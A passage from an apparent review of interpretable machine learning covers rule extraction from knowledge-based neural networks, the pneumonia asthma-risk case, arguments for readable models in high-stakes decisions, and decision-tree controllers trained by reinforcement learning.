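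Four of the nine rules are still weighted sums of four to seven terms each. Towell and Shavlik admit that the list is "somewhat murky", though far easier to read than 3,000 links, and note that biologists already used a similar format. The comparison that KBANN makes possible is still clear enough to take to an expert. It shows that training discarded conformation and loosened the other patterns.

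### Whether a unit keeps its meaning

The recovered rules mention minus-35 only because a unit had that name before training. The extraction method assumes that the name still fits after training. It also assumes that every unit is close to fully on or fully off. A developer can enforce the second assumption by making the switch between on and off steeper, but no equally simple adjustment keeps a name accurate.

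Training compares only the network's final output with the right answer, so it doesn't penalize a change in what the minus-35 unit detects as long as the output is right. In principle, the minus-35 and minus-10 units could swap what they detect. The network would still classify every sequence as before, because an AND treats its conditions alike, but both units' names would be wrong.

Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and concluded that the meanings "usually are quite stable". The earlier of their two extraction papers says that inspection supports the assumption but gives no figures. The later one also cites 1986 work by Sutton suggesting that the assumption may not hold in general.

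The recovered promoter rules allow a partial check of whether the network's units kept their original roles. The minus-35 rules refer to letters from position −37 onward, and the minus-10 rules to letters from position −14 onward. The source rules describe the same regions, so these units did not swap roles or shift to another part of the sequence. This is good evidence, but only for one small network that started close to a reasonable set of rules.

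A reader can check whether a rule's name fits its conditions because each input is a particular letter at a particular position, with a fixed meaning. If the inputs were the pixels of a camera image, a reader could learn very little from the conditions for a unit named "red light". Researchers have since proved that such units can change meaning while the network's answers stay correct, as the section on driving decisions explains.

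Towell and Shavlik also describe a way to discourage drift, although they did not use it in these experiments. For each weight, it adds a penalty to the training error proportional to d²/(1 + d²), where d is the distance the weight has moved from its starting value. The penalty levels off as d grows, so one large change adds less to the error than many moderate ones. Training then tends to leave most of the experts' weights almost unchanged and concentrate its corrections in a few places, where a person can find them. The size of the penalty sets the balance between fitting the examples and staying close to the source rules.

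### When the experts leave out a rule

Training can remove a condition from a rule by weakening its link, or add one by strengthening one of the extra links. It cannot create units, so the network has none to represent a missing rule. Opitz and Shavlik demonstrate this with a small invented rule set in which two rules lead to the conclusion b. They added a third rule, "b if e and g and not d", to the concept the network had to learn, but not to the rules KBANN used to build the network. Even when trained on every possible example, the network could not learn the concept completely.

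Training can only make up for a missing rule by altering an existing unit to cover part of that rule as well as its own. This harms the trace more than an ordinary error would, because the unit is still named after only its original rule, and training may have made a correct rule incorrect.

The splice-junction rules were missing terms of this kind, so Towell, Craven and Shavlik added five units by hand. Each covered a window of about 20 letters and started with random weights close to zero. Both the network and the recovered rules became more accurate, but the new units had no names, so the researchers had to label them by the stretch of DNA they covered until somebody could work out their biological significance. Rules were also harder to extract, because these units were less reliably fully on or fully off.

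The rules recovered from the new units were at least short and fairly consistent. Four typical rules had 20 conditions in total, and 14 of those reappeared in at least six of nine further training runs on slightly different data.

TopGen, a later program by Opitz and Shavlik, chooses where to add units to the network. It runs the training examples through the network and counts how often each unit seems to be wrongly off or wrongly on. If a unit is wrongly off too often, TopGen adds a unit that gives another way to reach the same conclusion, much like a new rule. If a unit is wrongly on too often, TopGen adds a unit that acts as a further condition. It then trains the enlarged network, compares it with the others it has tried, and continues from the best one.

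TopGen only adds to the original network, and it stopped improving after 10 to 30 attempts. REGENT, its successor, searches more widely by keeping a population of 20 networks. It makes some new networks by adding units as TopGen does, and others by combining parts of two existing networks. When it divides a network, it tends to keep strongly linked units together, since these usually belong to the same rule. It scores every candidate on examples held back from training.

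Opitz and Shavlik compared the three programs on larger versions of the promoter data and rules, on 1,200 splice-junction examples, and on DNA sites where ribosomes bind. TopGen and REGENT each tried 500 networks.

| Task | Source rules | Hidden units, KBANN | Hidden units, TopGen (average) | Hidden units, REGENT (average) | Error rate, REGENT | Reduction in KBANN's error rate by REGENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
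| Ribosome-binding sites | 17 | 18 | 42 | 70 | 8.2% | 12% |
| Splice junctions | 23 | 21 | 28 | 32 | 4.1% | 22% |
| Promoters | 31 | 31 | 40 | 75 | 4.2% | 33% |

The source rules still contributed to these results. When REGENT started from random networks instead, its error rate rose to 9.7% for ribosome-binding sites, 6.3% for splice junctions and 5.1% for promoters.

REGENT's networks were more accurate than KBANN's, but their decisions were harder to trace. For promoters, they had on average more than twice as many hidden units, and no expert had named the additional ones. Opitz and Shavlik inspected some of the networks and found large portions that did nothing or duplicated other parts. They suggest pruning the final network, which might make it easier to understand, though the useful units that REGENT added would still have no names.

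### A 2026 pipeline that rebuilds the network from its rules

In KBANN, the trained network still makes the decisions, and the recovered rules describe it. In *From MLPs to Logic* (a workshop paper from July 2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie instead replace the network with one built from the recovered rules. They start with an ordinary network trained on medical data without any source rules. They fit a decision tree to its answers, a form of extraction by queries covered in its own section below, and turn each path through the tree into a rule. A second tool then compiles the rules into a new network, in which each layer performs comparisons, ANDs and ORs.

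The first test used 569 cases from a breast cancer data set. The original network was 94% accurate. The tree produced 14 rules, which were 89% accurate once compiled. Alsowail and colleagues then removed each rule, each pair and each group of three in turn, rebuilding the network 469 times. Accuracy fell to 36% when they removed one of the rules and rose to 92% when they removed one group of three.

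They also ranked the rules by *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory of how much each rule contributes on average across all possible combinations with the others. The top four rules alone were 92% accurate. On a larger diabetes data set, the original network was 77% accurate, all 31 extracted rules together 72%, and a selection of eight 73%.

The breast cancer gains are small in absolute terms, since the rise from 89% to 92% is about five cases out of 171 (30% of the data). The accuracies after each single removal also correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 171, which suggests that the researchers tested the removals on the same cases they used for the final score. That would somewhat inflate the result.

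Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but report no value for it. Judging by the accuracies, the original breast cancer network and the 14 rules could disagree on 5% to 17% of cases. That disagreement would be serious if the rules were meant to explain the original network. It matters less if a hospital uses the rebuilt network, because that network can only do what its rules state, and an auditor can read the whole model by reading four rules. Using the rebuilt network instead of the original lowers accuracy by two percentage points for breast cancer and four for diabetes.

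The rebuilt network is less suited to further training than KBANN's. In the published code, the result of a comparison, such as whether a measurement exceeds a threshold, jumps from 0 to 1. Training needs gradual changes in output to determine whether to raise or lower a threshold, so it could not adjust these thresholds unless someone replaced the jump with a smooth curve, as KBANN does. Alsowail and colleagues nonetheless describe the network as differentiable, which would allow training to adjust it.

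The pipeline also has no source rules to compare the result with. One of the 31 rules from the diabetes network classifies a person as having diabetes based on their level of education alone. A physician could object to that rule, but the pipeline cannot flag it as a departure from expert rules because it has none on record.

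## Pneumonia risk: a dangerous pattern found because one model was readable

Like the diabetes pipeline, a pneumonia study in the 1990s had no written source rules. But its clinicians knew from experience that one of the learned rules had to be wrong, and because they objected, a neural network was not used on patients.

### Eight models and a strange rule

Many people with pneumonia can recover at home on antibiotics, which is cheaper and more comfortable than a hospital stay. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of identifying these patients. The team used the records of 14,199 people admitted to 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 findings that might predict death, including age, blood pressure and asthma. The team built each model from 9,847 of the records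 and tested it on the other 4,352.

The eight methods included a neural network with about 600 weights, a program that learns if-then rules, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings and converts the total into a probability. When each model labeled about 30% of the test patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died. The network, logistic regression and a type of decision tree shared the lowest error rates, but all the models were within one percentage point of each other.

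*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One program generates many candidate rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". A second program selects a subset that keeps the total cost of errors low. In one setting, the team made the cost of labeling a patient who died "low risk" 30 times that of the opposite error. The selected rules then labeled 35% of the test patients low risk, and about 1% of those patients died, the rate the clinicians had asked for.

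On one of the pneumonia data sets, the rule learner also produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A program that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk.

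Testing the models on more patients from the same hospitals could not have exposed the problem. Asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care, so following the rule would have made a model more accurate. Both 1990s papers state the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a low risk at home. This assumption failed for asthma patients. Neither paper prints the asthma rule, so the story depends on the account that Caruana, a member of the original team, published with new colleagues two decades later. They also fitted a new model to the same 14,199 records and found the same pattern.

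### Why the team set the network aside

The asthma rule came from a separate model trained to make the same kind of prediction, not from the network itself. The team inferred that the network must have learned the pattern too, which was reasonable because logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight. But there is no measurement of how closely the separate model's rules match the network's behavior. The team could have checked for the asthma pattern by switching the asthma input on and off for each patient and comparing the network's predictions, but no such test appears in the published account.

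Caruana and colleagues write that the team could have repaired the network by retraining it without asthma patients, removing asthma from its inputs, or changing the training data so that every asthma patient counted as a death. The team decided against using the network because they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Switching an input on and off is a slow way to find such a problem unless someone already suspects it.

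The team used logistic regression instead. It contained the same error, but a person could see the weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

To audit the learned rule, the clinicians had to both read it and know the contrary rule, that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In effect, they checked it against a source rule that nobody had written down. Someone without medical training could have read the learned rule just as easily and accepted it as a discovery.

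### An additive model that a physician can edit

The model that Caruana and colleagues fitted in 2015 was a *generalized additive model* with pairwise terms. It calculates a risk score for each patient:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve learned from the data, which a physician can view as a graph. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A term with two inputs appears as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 terms with one input and 10 terms with two, the latter chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so the probability of death is p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

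Suppose a patient's score is −2.2 without the asthma term, which means a 10% risk of death. If the asthma term were −0.5 (an invented figure), the score would fall to −2.7 and the risk to 6%. An expert can delete the term, which returns the risk to 10%, or change it to +0.5, which raises the risk to 15%. Neither edit changes the other terms. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias predictions up or down overall.

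The expert can't determine from the data how far to raise the asthma term, because the data include no asthma patients who stayed at home. The expert has to choose the number using medical judgment, and somebody should record the reason, because the graph doesn't contain its own justification, just as MYCIN's rules didn't. Deleting asthma before training would be less precise than adjusting its term afterward. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining changes the graphs for related inputs. For example, the term for wheezing might take over part of the asthma effect.

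In the other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had not recognized either problem. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 because the database recorded every rate in that range as zero, meaning "normal". Other patterns remain unexplained, such as a small jump in risk at age 67, which might reflect retirement, a change of insurance or chance.

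The readable additive model was almost as accurate as the neural network. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The additive model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. They give no exact figure for the network on these records, but say it beat logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put it at roughly 0.86. Some of the additive model's advantage came from learning its own curves. Its score fell by about 0.01 when they gave it the age bands and other ranges that medical experts had drawn up for the earlier study.

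A physician can look through 56 graphs, but a second model in the same paper, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. It was about as accurate as the best unreadable method Caruana and colleagues tried. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to the predicted risk. Such a list explains one prediction well, but a reviewer who sees only the top terms might never see a dangerous term that lowers the predicted risk.

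### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In a talk, Caruana (2017) concluded that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that developers should use readable models for such decisions from the start, instead of fitting surrogates to unreadable ones.

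Rudin argues that a surrogate can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which. A surrogate can also match the original's output for the wrong reason, and the user can't detect this from a fidelity figure. For example, models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in US data. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model closely with a rule about race, even though the model never uses race.

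Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses;
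- anyone with more than three priors.

A learning program found these rules, although they look like something a person might have written. Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

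Rudin suggests that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would only require developers to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

Two results from a breast cancer study show when this rule would apply. In *REM* (2021), Shams, Dimanov and colleagues extracted rules from neural networks that classify tumors by gene activity. For telling two tissue types apart, the network was 88.2% accurate and the rules 88.6%, so a hospital could use the rules and discard the network. For predicting whether a tumor had estrogen receptors, which affects the choice of treatment, the network was 95.7% accurate and the rules 92.1%, and the two disagreed on 7.4% of patients, or about 29 of the 396 in each test. If a hospital kept this network for its accuracy, the rules would wrongly explain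 its predictions for some of those patients. The rule sets were also long, typically with more than 100 rules.

### Images, lost accuracy and false confidence

Rudin's argument is weakest for images and free text. A radiologist would learn nothing from a graph of risk against the brightness of one pixel. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, but argues that developers can still build some of it in. That would be worth doing because networks can learn to rely on irrelevant details. In one of Rudin's examples, a network that read chest x-rays had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of x-ray machine rather than the patient's condition.

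Interpretability methods have not yet produced anything like an editable asthma term for language models. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether methods that read and alter a model's internal states could correct its failures to recognize medical emergencies, using two models and 400 patient descriptions, with physicians' judgments as the standard. The methods could not correct the errors even though the models' internal states represented the hazards almost perfectly, which shows that finding a pattern in a network is not enough to let a person change it.

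A second objection is that even a small loss of accuracy can harm patients. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) make this case in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, using a newer set of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. Their models predicted death, severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care. Following their best network would have meant admitting 43% of the 686 test patients, whereas physicians had admitted 59%. They estimated that a similar reduction across US emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year. The estimate assumes that patients sent home on the network's predictions would have done equally well there, the assumption that fails for asthma.

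It also compares the network with physicians, not with a readable model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by choosing a readable model. On the same patients, the network's AUC was 0.863 and that of a set of 35 learned rules was 0.851, a difference that was not statistically significant. Logistic regression did much worse, at 0.774, and Caruana and colleagues cite that gap as evidence that the network was far more accurate. But logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients instead of 1,601, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that the way they selected its variables caused the drop. In these data, then, the readable rules were only slightly less accurate than the network. However, a test on 686 patients could easily miss a real difference of one or two hundredths, which might still matter for a disease this common.

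The third objection is that a readable model can mislead its readers. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023), a survey, points out that hidden factors can distort readable models too. The asthma graph, for example, accurately describes the model but gives a false impression of the disease. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting their graphs as causal.

### Whether readable models help people catch errors

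A readable model protects patients only if people who can see how it works notice its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its weights and prediction or only its prediction. For nearly every apartment, all participants saw the same prediction, so any difference in their behavior came from how the model was presented.

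People who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. They followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. Judging by the test statistics, the difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment (1,250 participants) and about a third in the second (750 participants).

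The extra detail probably distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and those shown the weights corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. A hospital could easily do both by asking for the physician's judgment first and flagging unusual patients.

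Results with professionals are mixed. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment in which professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases. An earlier study in the same setting had found that a model's predictions and explanations affected how often analysts decided correctly, but when researchers made the setup more like the analysts' real work, they found no benefit from either. ScienceBlog describes an experiment led by Maria De-Arteaga at the University of Texas, in which participants could overrule a program that guessed from online biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Explanations made their decisions neither better nor fairer. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), however, found a benefit, and argues that experts can correct a prediction only if they have some way to judge its accuracy.

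Expertise may explain part of the disagreement. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports an MIT study of skin disease in which non-experts deferred to an AI assistant based on a language model even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors. That fits the pneumonia case, where the asthma rule looked wrong only to people who already knew about asthma.

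In all of these experiments, people judged one case at a time, usually with an explanation of a single prediction. The pneumonia team instead examined a whole model before anyone used it, looking for patterns that contradicted medical knowledge. The null results are therefore evidence against showing a busy physician more detail with each prediction, but they are little evidence about whether such an audit works. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults like the asthma pattern in both an additive model and a network, then counting how many of the faults clinicians find in each.

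## An expert's decision tree that goes on learning

The pneumonia models learned from records of past patients. A *controller*, a program that picks an action from the current state, often has no such records. It can instead use *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. A controller that starts with no knowledge may waste a huge number of attempts, so developers have a reason to begin with what a person already knows.

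*Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (Silva and Gombolay, 2019) describes *ProLoNets* (Propositional Logic Nets). A person supplies a decision tree, a program turns it into a neural network, and reinforcement learning improves the network. KBANN, a forerunner, used rules and labeled examples. A ProLoNet starts with the shape of the person's tree, so every node begins with a known source rule, but nothing in the training keeps the node matched to that rule.

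### From a person's tree to a network

A decision tree asks a yes/no question at each node and follows the answer to the next node, until it reaches a leaf that names an action. A ProLoNet replaces each hard question with a soft one that training can adjust:

D = σ(α(w·x − c))

Here x is the list of inputs that describe the state, w holds one weight for each input, w·x is the weighted sum, and c is the threshold. The function σ is KBANN's smooth switch, so D is the probability that the node answers "yes". α sets how sharp the answer is. At α = 0, D is always 0.5, and at a high α the node behaves almost like an ordinary yes/no question. Silva and Gombolay start α at 1 and let training change it.

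The worked example uses cart pole, a standard test in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The four inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Suppose a person says to move left if the cart is right of center, and right otherwise. The node gets the weights [1, 0, 0, 0] and the threshold 0. The "yes" leaf gets [1, 0], which puts all its weight on moving left, and the "no" leaf gets [0, 1].

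In the state [2, 1, 0, 3], the weighted sum is 2, so the node outputs σ(2) = 0.88. The network multiplies each leaf by the probability of reaching it and adds the results:

0.88 × [1, 0] + 0.12 × [0, 1] = [0.88, 0.12]

The controller therefore moves left with probability 0.88. In a deeper tree, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. A leaf reached by a "yes" and then a "no" has probability D₁(1 − D₂).

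Silva and Gombolay's general description also passes the sums through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The worked example omits this step, which would lower the probability of moving left to 0.68. With or without the softmax, the untrained network follows the person's rule loosely. When the cart is at 0.1, just right of center, the node outputs 0.52, close to a coin flip. Some of this looseness is deliberate, because a controller that always follows the rule cannot learn a better one.

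A person's tree may also be too small to express a good strategy, so ProLoNets can grow. The program keeps a second, deeper copy of the network, with a new node and two new leaves, all randomly initialized, in place of each original leaf. It trains both networks, but only the smaller one chooses actions. If a leaf in the smaller network still splits its probability evenly between actions, say 50–50 between left and right, while the two leaves that replace it in the deeper copy each strongly favor one action, the program moves that part of the deeper copy into the smaller network.

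### How much the person's tree helped

Silva and Gombolay wrote the starting trees themselves for four tasks. The first was cart pole, and the second was lunar lander, in which the controller fires engines to land a small craft gently. The other two came from the strategy game StarCraft II. In the smaller one, three units hunt enemies called Zerglings. The larger one is a simplified version of the full game, with 193 inputs and 44 actions.

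Starting from the expert's tree made little difference in cart pole, where the average score was 449, compared with 401 for a ProLoNet that started from random values. It mattered far more for the Zerglings, where the scores were 8.9 and −1.3. In the full game, the starting tree won between 11% and 14% of its games, depending on the opponent's level. After training, it won every game against the two easiest computer opponents, 82% against the medium one and 26% against the hard one. No other method won a game, including one that first imitated the same expert tree and one that copied the tree's structure into a network but not its rules.

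Silva and Gombolay tested the effect of a bad tree by reversing the sign of randomly chosen weights, thresholds and leaf values, at rates of about 5%, 10% and 15%. In the Zergling task, the score fell from 8.9 to between 4.1 and 5.9, still much better than a random start. In lunar lander, it fell from 86 to between 45 and 50, below the 55 scored by a random start. The lunar lander scores varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a few wrong rules can cancel the benefit of the right ones. The cart pole scores showed no clear pattern.

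The researchers then asked 15 people, mostly computer science students, to build decision trees for a simulated wildfire. Two drones had to stay as close as possible to two moving fires without communicating. Each participant talked through a strategy, then built a tree from ready-made actions and checks, such as whether a fire was to the west. The score is the negative of the distance to the fires, so closer to zero is better.

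| | Before training (median) | After training (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' trees | −23 | −7.9 |
| Random start | −87 | −52 |

The participants' trees did better before training than the random networks did after it. Training also improved the participants' trees significantly, so the original trees were useful but not optimal. A trace matters most in this situation, because the final controller succeeds because of the person's rules but no longer follows all of them.

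### What training leaves of the source rule

At intervals during training, Silva and Gombolay measured the average squared distance between their networks' weights, thresholds and leaf values and the values they started with. They conclude that the finished controllers "are not rehashes of the originals".

An average distance doesn't show which rule changed, or whether any did. If training doubles a node's weights and its threshold, the parameters change a lot, but the boundary between "yes" and "no" stays in place and only becomes sharper. A smaller change in the parameters can replace the rule completely.

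In an invented example of this, training changes the cart-pole node's weights from [1, 0, 0, 0] to [0.1, 0, −6, 0] and leaves the threshold at 0 and α at 1. The cart is 1 unit right of center, and the pole leans right by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees. The original node outputs σ(1) = 0.73 and favors moving left, as the person said. The trained node outputs σ(0.1 − 0.6) = 0.38 and favors moving right. If the pole leans left by the same amount, the trained node outputs 0.67 and favors moving left.

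The trained node now tests the angle of the pole. This is probably a better test, since pushing the cart toward the side where the pole leans brings the cart back under the pole. The node is still at the top of the tree and still leads to the same two leaves, but its label in any diagram drawn before training, "right of center?", no longer describes what it tests.

The states that reach a node can also change while its rule stays the same. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that changing a question near the top of a tree can completely change the path a given state takes. A lower node might therefore still contain the expert's exact rule but apply it to different situations from the ones the expert had in mind.

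The nodes that a ProLoNet adds have no expert source. They start with random values, and their tests are learned entirely from the reward. A trace can record only which leaf each node replaced, and that leaf may have come from the expert. Without the added nodes, the lunar lander score was 49 instead of 86, but the Zergling result was almost the same.

The reasons for the rules are also easy to lose. Silva and Gombolay explain that their lunar lander tree checks repeatedly whether both legs are on the ground because the lander tended to keep firing its side engines after a successful landing. If training gradually removed those checks, a reviewer would know what to test for only from this explanation.

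### Turning soft trees back into crisp ones

Even without any drift, a trained soft tree is hard to read. Each node may combine every input, and every leaf contributes something to every decision. In a follow-up, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, convert the soft tree into an ordinary, or *crisp*, one:

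1. In each node, keep only the input with the largest weight.
2. Divide the threshold by that weight, so that the node compares one raw input with one number.
3. Replace the smooth switch with a hard yes or no.
4. In each leaf, keep only the action with the highest value.

In the invented cart-pole node, the recovered rule depends on how "largest weight" is defined. Silva and colleagues' formula, read literally, selects the 0.1 on position. The recovered rule would then be "right of center", which is exactly what the person said but not what the node does. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same step as choosing the weight with the largest magnitude, which is the one on angle. The recovered rule is then "if the pole leans left, move left". This is close to what the trained node does, but it ignores the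 cart's position, which still decides the move when the pole is nearly upright.

Silva and colleagues compared the rewards of their best soft trees, which did not start from an expert's rules, before and after conversion. In cart pole the reward barely changed, from 500 to 499.5. It fell from −32.0 to −36.4 in the wildfire task and from 6.6 to 4.2 in the Zergling task. In lunar lander it dropped sharply, from 97.9 to −88.

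Other groups' results are worse. When Marton and colleagues applied the conversion, the cart-pole score fell from 500 to 128, and the score for swinging a pendulum upright fell from −310 to −1,343. Across their control tasks, the average gap between the trained tree and its crisp version was about three standard deviations; a gap of 0.8 already counts as large.

Paleja and colleagues adapted the soft trees to *continuous control*, where the output is a quantity, such as a steering angle, instead of a choice from a list. The table gives average rewards for their trees before and after conversion, and for two alternatives that the next part explains. The last four tasks involve driving.

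| Task | Soft tree | Same tree made crisp | Trained crisp, constant outputs | Trained crisp, two-input formulas | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 5 | 984 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lunar lander | 226 | −452 | 192 | 258 | 299 |
| Lane keeping | 465 | −43,526 | 374 | 459 | 478 |
| Single-lane ring road | 121 | 68 | 121 | 122 | 122 |
| Multi-lane ring road | 1,248 | 665 | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1,012 |
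| Figure-eight road | 1,033 | 323 | 1,004 | 1,089 | 1,104 |

If a crisp tree can't keep a car in its lane and the soft tree can, the crisp tree describes the soft one poorly. But a high reward doesn't show that the two trees make the same decisions. The crisp cart-pole tree that scored 499.5 could still choose different actions from the soft tree in many states, as long as the pole stayed up. An auditor would need to compare the two trees' actions state by state.

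### Trees that are crisp while they learn

The conversion gap disappears if the tree is already crisp during training, because the tree that earns the reward is then the same one that a person reads. Paleja and colleagues' *interpretable continuous control trees* (ICCTs) use this idea. Each node computes its soft answer, selects the input with the largest weight, and makes a hard decision, which the controller acts on. To adjust the weights, the training program uses the slope of the soft version, because a hard yes or no has no useful slope.

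Each leaf holds either a constant or a short formula. In one lunar lander tree, a leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. With two inputs in each formula, ICCTs performed nearly as well as the large networks on most tasks and beat them on the multi-lane road. The best of three networks of different sizes scored 1,240 on that road, about 3% less than the tree. Paleja and colleagues report a 33% advantage, which is relative to the average of the three.

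They also simulated a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, where the car had to join from one ramp and leave by another. The simulator prevents real crashes, so a "collision" here means extremely hard braking. Over ten test drives, the best ICCT, with four leaves and 49 parameters, had no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes. A network with 862 parameters matched that safety record with a slightly lower reward, and one with 71,426 parameters had one collision, two hard brakes and three unsafe lane changes. But another four-leaf ICCT, with one input per formula, made 30 unsafe lane changes, so a readable controller isn't necessarily safe. Ten drives are also too few to say much about rare events.

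In a harder simulation of Interstate 280 in California, two of the ICCTs earned clearly higher rewards than the networks. Paleja and colleagues also ran an ICCT on one of 14 small robot cars on a figure-eight track, while a screen highlighted the nodes behind each decision.

Crisp trees are also easier to check against their source rules. Each node splits the range of one input, so each leaf covers a simple box of states. A program can calculate the highest and lowest output in every box, in time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of inputs. An engineer could use these bounds to prove, without relying on a choice of test cases, that the car never accelerates beyond a set limit when a person is within 5 meters.

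In a user study, 34 people calculated by hand what a controller would do. They were faster and more accurate with a tree than with a network, and they rated the tree as easier to interpret. They did about as well with a version of the tree written out as paragraphs. None of them had to find a fault, though, and in the apartment-price experiments described earlier, people who could predict a model's output well were no better at catching its mistakes. These results therefore provide little evidence about auditing.

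Reading a tree can still reveal a fault that its score does not. Marton and colleagues' own method also trains a crisp tree directly, and they used it on a small grid world where the controller had to avoid lava and reach a goal. The controller succeeded every time, but its tree contained no test for the goal. It had learned to follow the wall and stay out of the lava, which was enough because the goal was always in the same corner. When they moved the goal and the lava, the controller got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree identified the goal.

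Training a decision tree as the controller is less common than fitting a tree to a finished controller. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists ten works that do the first and 17 that do the second. Training a tree as the controller can also reduce performance. In lunar lander, Marton and colleagues' crisp tree scored −57, while a neural network scored 241.

ICCTs begin as symmetrical trees with no expert source, so an auditor can read every rule but has no earlier version to compare it with. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to tracing learned rules back to a person's strategy. People describe a strategy in ordinary language, a program translates the description into a tree, reinforcement learning improves the tree, and a conversion step makes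 it crisp so that the program can explain it back to the user. The translation matched the tree the person had built in 87% of cases for a taxi task and 81% for a highway task, so in roughly one highway case in five the trace was already wrong before training began. The final conversion can introduce further errors, as it did in the experiments above.

### A change record for each node

The ProLoNets that Silva and Gombolay built had between 9 and 14 nodes at the start, few enough for a person to review one by one. A useful record for each node would contain:

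- the expert's rule in the expert's own words, with the reason for it, or, for an added node, when it appeared and which leaf it replaced;
- the weights, threshold and α before and after training, along with the values of any leaves directly below;
- the share of the decision that belongs to each input, by name;
- the states that reach the node, before and after training;
- how often the trained node and the source rule answer differently in those states, with the dangerous ones listed separately;
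- the controller's score with the source rule put back in that node and everything else left alone;
- an expert's verdict on the change, with a reason.

For the shares, Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, provides a simple formula. Divide the size of each weight by the total size of all the node's weights to get its share, ρ. The effective number of inputs is then 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

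N = 1 / (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …)

A node that uses one input has N = 1, and a node that uses four inputs equally has N = 4. Yang found an average N of 2.94 in a soft cart-pole tree. Adding a penalty for spreading weight across inputs reduced the average to 1.62, and both trees succeeded in every test. However, Yang tried only two random starts for each reinforcement learning task. On a wine data set, the same kind of penalty lowered accuracy from 100% to 94%.

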